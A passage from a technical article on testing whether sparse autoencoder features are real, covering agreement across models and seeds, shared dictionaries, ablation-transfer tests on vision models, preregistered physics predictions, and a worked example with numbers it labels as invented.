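SAEs trained on different networks share fewer causes of error than two SAEs trained on one network, because the networks have different weights. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, trained SAEs on a range of models, including image and text models. For one measure, they found each item's nearest neighbours in two models and calculated the fraction that appeared on both lists. If four of the ten items nearest to "river" are the same in both models, the score for "river" is 0.4. The SAEs' sparse activations often agreed across models more than the original vectors did.

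This suggests that SAEs capture something models have in common, which supports the idea of universal features. But two models can give an item the same neighbours even if their SAEs divide the concepts differently, so the result doesn't confirm individual features. Bangachev and colleagues also found that language models and text-embedding models agreed more on common words than on rare ones. Poor agreement between networks is therefore weak evidence that a rare feature isn't real, as is poor agreement between seeds.

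A feature with a counterpart in another network should not be an artefact of one network alone, but it could still be an artefact of the text or the SAE design. To rule out simple effects of the text, researchers could check whether the counterpart still fires on the same inputs after they reword them without changing the meaning.

### When several models share one dictionary

*SharedSAE* (2026) trains one dictionary on four language models together, with a common list of latents and a separate encoder and decoder for each model. It reports that these latents fire together more consistently across models than latents from separate SAEs that are matched after training. The shared dictionary is useful for anyone who wants one set of labels for all four models. But the agreement may not show that the models share those concepts, because training rewarded it.

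Some earlier shared dictionaries are crosscoders, which are SAEs that reconstruct several layers or models from one set of latents. According to *SharedSAE*, these earlier methods reconstruct activations worse when only one model's activations determine which latents fire. A latent may therefore look shared only because the method combined information from several models. *SharedSAE* avoids this particular problem by training with each model's activations determining the latents on their own. In *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, a gate learned during training determines which latents count as shared, so that classification is a result of the method and needs testing too.

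A better test uses a model that was left out of the joint training. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) trained one SAE on activations from four language models, after converting them to a common format, and then tested it on a fifth model, OLMo. The SAE left 10.6% of OLMo's variance unexplained, compared with 13.2% to 14.5% for the four models used in training.

Oddly, the new model, OLMo, did best. It had its own adapter, a trained component that converts its activations to the common format, and the adapter may have moved them into a region that the SAE handles well. The result shows that researchers can translate OLMo's activations into the shared dictionary, but OLMo may not have the same features. Repeating the test with a randomly initialized network in place of OLMo would show how much an adapter can achieve without shared concepts. Researchers could also train an SAE on OLMo alone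 and check whether that SAE's latents fire on the same inputs as the shared ones.

### Does removing the match have the same effect?

Two features can point the same way but fire on different inputs, so removing them can change a network in different ways. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested how often this happens in two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li trained five SAEs with different seeds in each setting and paired their features by direction. For each pair, Li subtracted one feature's contribution from the activations, recorded the change δ in the model's output, then did the same with its match to get a change δ′. The error is

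Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

where both sums run over the same images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. A match whose removal had the right effect at half the strength would just pass. Li calls a match strong if the similarity exceeds 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder directions.

| Setting | Pairs that passed, of 2,560 | Strong matches | Strong matches that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 512 | 59% |
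| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, smaller SAE | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 | 89% |

No weak match passed in these settings. Pairing features with SAEs whose decoders stayed random produced no passes in 3,200 attempts per setting, and shuffling the matches also produced none. So features that recur across seeds often have the same effect, but 208 of the 512 strong matches at layer 6 did not.

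The failures partly reflect how lenient the usual threshold is. Before the change passes through later layers, the error for a pair is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the similarity of the two decoder directions, ρ is the similarity of the two features' activations across the images, and r is how strongly the match fires relative to the original. At the best possible r, the error equals 1 − (cρ)², so cρ must be at least 0.87 for the error to be 0.25 or less. A pair with c = 0.7 would have an error of at least 0.51 even if both features fired identically.

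This calculation takes less compute, and it predicted the final outcome wrongly for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. But some errors arise later in the network. For example, one pair had an error of 0.178 where Li removed the feature and 0.451 at the output, and the discrepancy persisted on new images.

When runs were rewarded for agreeing, researchers should look for each feature's match in a fresh run. If MFR had made two SAEs identical, every pair of features would pass the test, including pairs of artefacts. A fresh run still can't expose an error that both runs share, because two copies of the same false feature will change the output in the same way. The test shows that a feature's effect doesn't depend on the seed, but showing that the effect is the right one requires a prediction that doesn't come from either SAE. Li tried to compare the features' meanings using labelled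 objects in the images, but the labels covered too few features.

Li's results come from independently trained SAEs on vision models, so they also don't show what the pass rates would be in language models or under a reward for agreement.

### Predictions made in advance

Physics is a rare case where a network's task suggests what it should represent. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) studied small networks trained to solve equations for heat, waves and fluids. During training, a network has to make the terms of its equation cancel, so it might represent those terms internally. Patil and colleagues calculated the terms from separate reference solutions, not from the network's own output, and compared them with the SAE's features.

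They ran the same analysis on "null networks", which were either untrained or trained on other equations, and found that some matches were misleading. In the network for the heat equation, one feature had a correlation of about 0.80 with the curvature of the solution. Features in the null networks correlated with it just as strongly, because almost any network can represent such a smooth function.

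Next, Patil and colleagues wrote down five predictions, with thresholds and scoring rules, and stored a timestamped record before training networks on three new equations. All five predictions held, and 23 of the 24 items passed. One prediction was that the trained networks would not stand out from the null networks in how well they represented the size of the solution, which any network can represent. For one fluid equation, a linear readout of the last hidden layer explained 99% of the variation in the diffusion term, compared with at most 15% in 95% of null networks.

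The evidence was weaker for individual SAE features than for the layer as a whole. Their correlations with the equation's terms ranged from 0.61 to 0.86, and the narrowest success was 0.692 against a null threshold of 0.660. The new equations also resembled some of those used to develop the method. None of the SAEs was rewarded for agreeing.

A more specific test on the earlier equations was to remove the feature that best matched a physical quantity. If that feature is real, removing it should change the solution mainly where the quantity is large. About 48% of the change fell in the fifth of the domain where the quantity was largest, compared with 21% to 26% for other features with an equally large overall effect. An artefact should behave like those other features, even if it recurs in every run.

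Preregistration, or writing down the predictions before running a test, prevents researchers from choosing the threshold, the matching rule or the value of k after seeing which one favours their method. Such choices can change the result. With weight regularization, for example, one measure of stability rose on MNIST while another fell. Preregistration doesn't make a weak test strong, but it can reveal when a result is less clear than it looks. Li fixed three comparisons in advance. The first succeeded everywhere, the second succeeded in one setting by a single pair and failed on new images, and the third couldn't be made because of the missing labels.

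Preregistration is already feasible for SAE research. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) was published with its preregistration document, code and data records. The preregistration for a test of MFR could specify the fresh seeds, the match rate that would count as an improvement, and how removing particular features is expected to change the output.

### A worked verdict

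Suppose researchers train five SAEs with a reward for agreement, and 97% of the 10,000 features in one SAE match features in the other four. They then run the following tests. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Test | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded group on Gaussian data | 93% match | 97% on real activations |
| Search in a fresh, unrewarded run | 50% match | 45% between two unrewarded runs |
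| Unrewarded SAEs on a random network | 4% match | 45% on the trained network |
| Removal of the feature and its match in the fresh run | 70% of matched pairs have the same effect | 0% after shuffling the matches |
| Preregistered predictions about the output | 60 of 100 sampled features pass | 10 of 100 control features pass |

The first result makes the 97% agreement nearly worthless as evidence, because the reward produces almost as much agreement where there is nothing to find. The fresh run is more useful, since it contains 5,000 of the features and 3,500 of those (70%) have the same effect there. The result from the random network suggests that most ordinary recurrence depends on what the network learned.

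The 100 features in the last test are a random sample of those 3,500. If artefacts pass as often as the controls, 10% of the time, and real features always pass, the share s of real features satisfies

s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.6

so s is about 0.56, or roughly 1,900 features. If real features pass only 80% of the time, s rises to 0.71, or 2,500 features. The researchers can reasonably claim that around 2,000 of the 10,000 features have the effects they were supposed to have, though the small sample leaves a wide margin of error.

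Failing these tests doesn't show that a feature isn't real. The 1,500 features that matched in direction but not in effect may be real features that the two runs represent differently. The 5,000 without a match may include rare features that the fresh run missed.

They also cannot yet credit the reward for the real features. An ordinary SAE would have about 4,500 features that match a fresh run. If 70% of those also had the same effect and passed the last test at the same rate, the same calculation would give between 1,750 and 2,250 real features. The reward would then have raised agreement within the group to 97% but added perhaps 200 real features, too few for a sample of 100 to detect.
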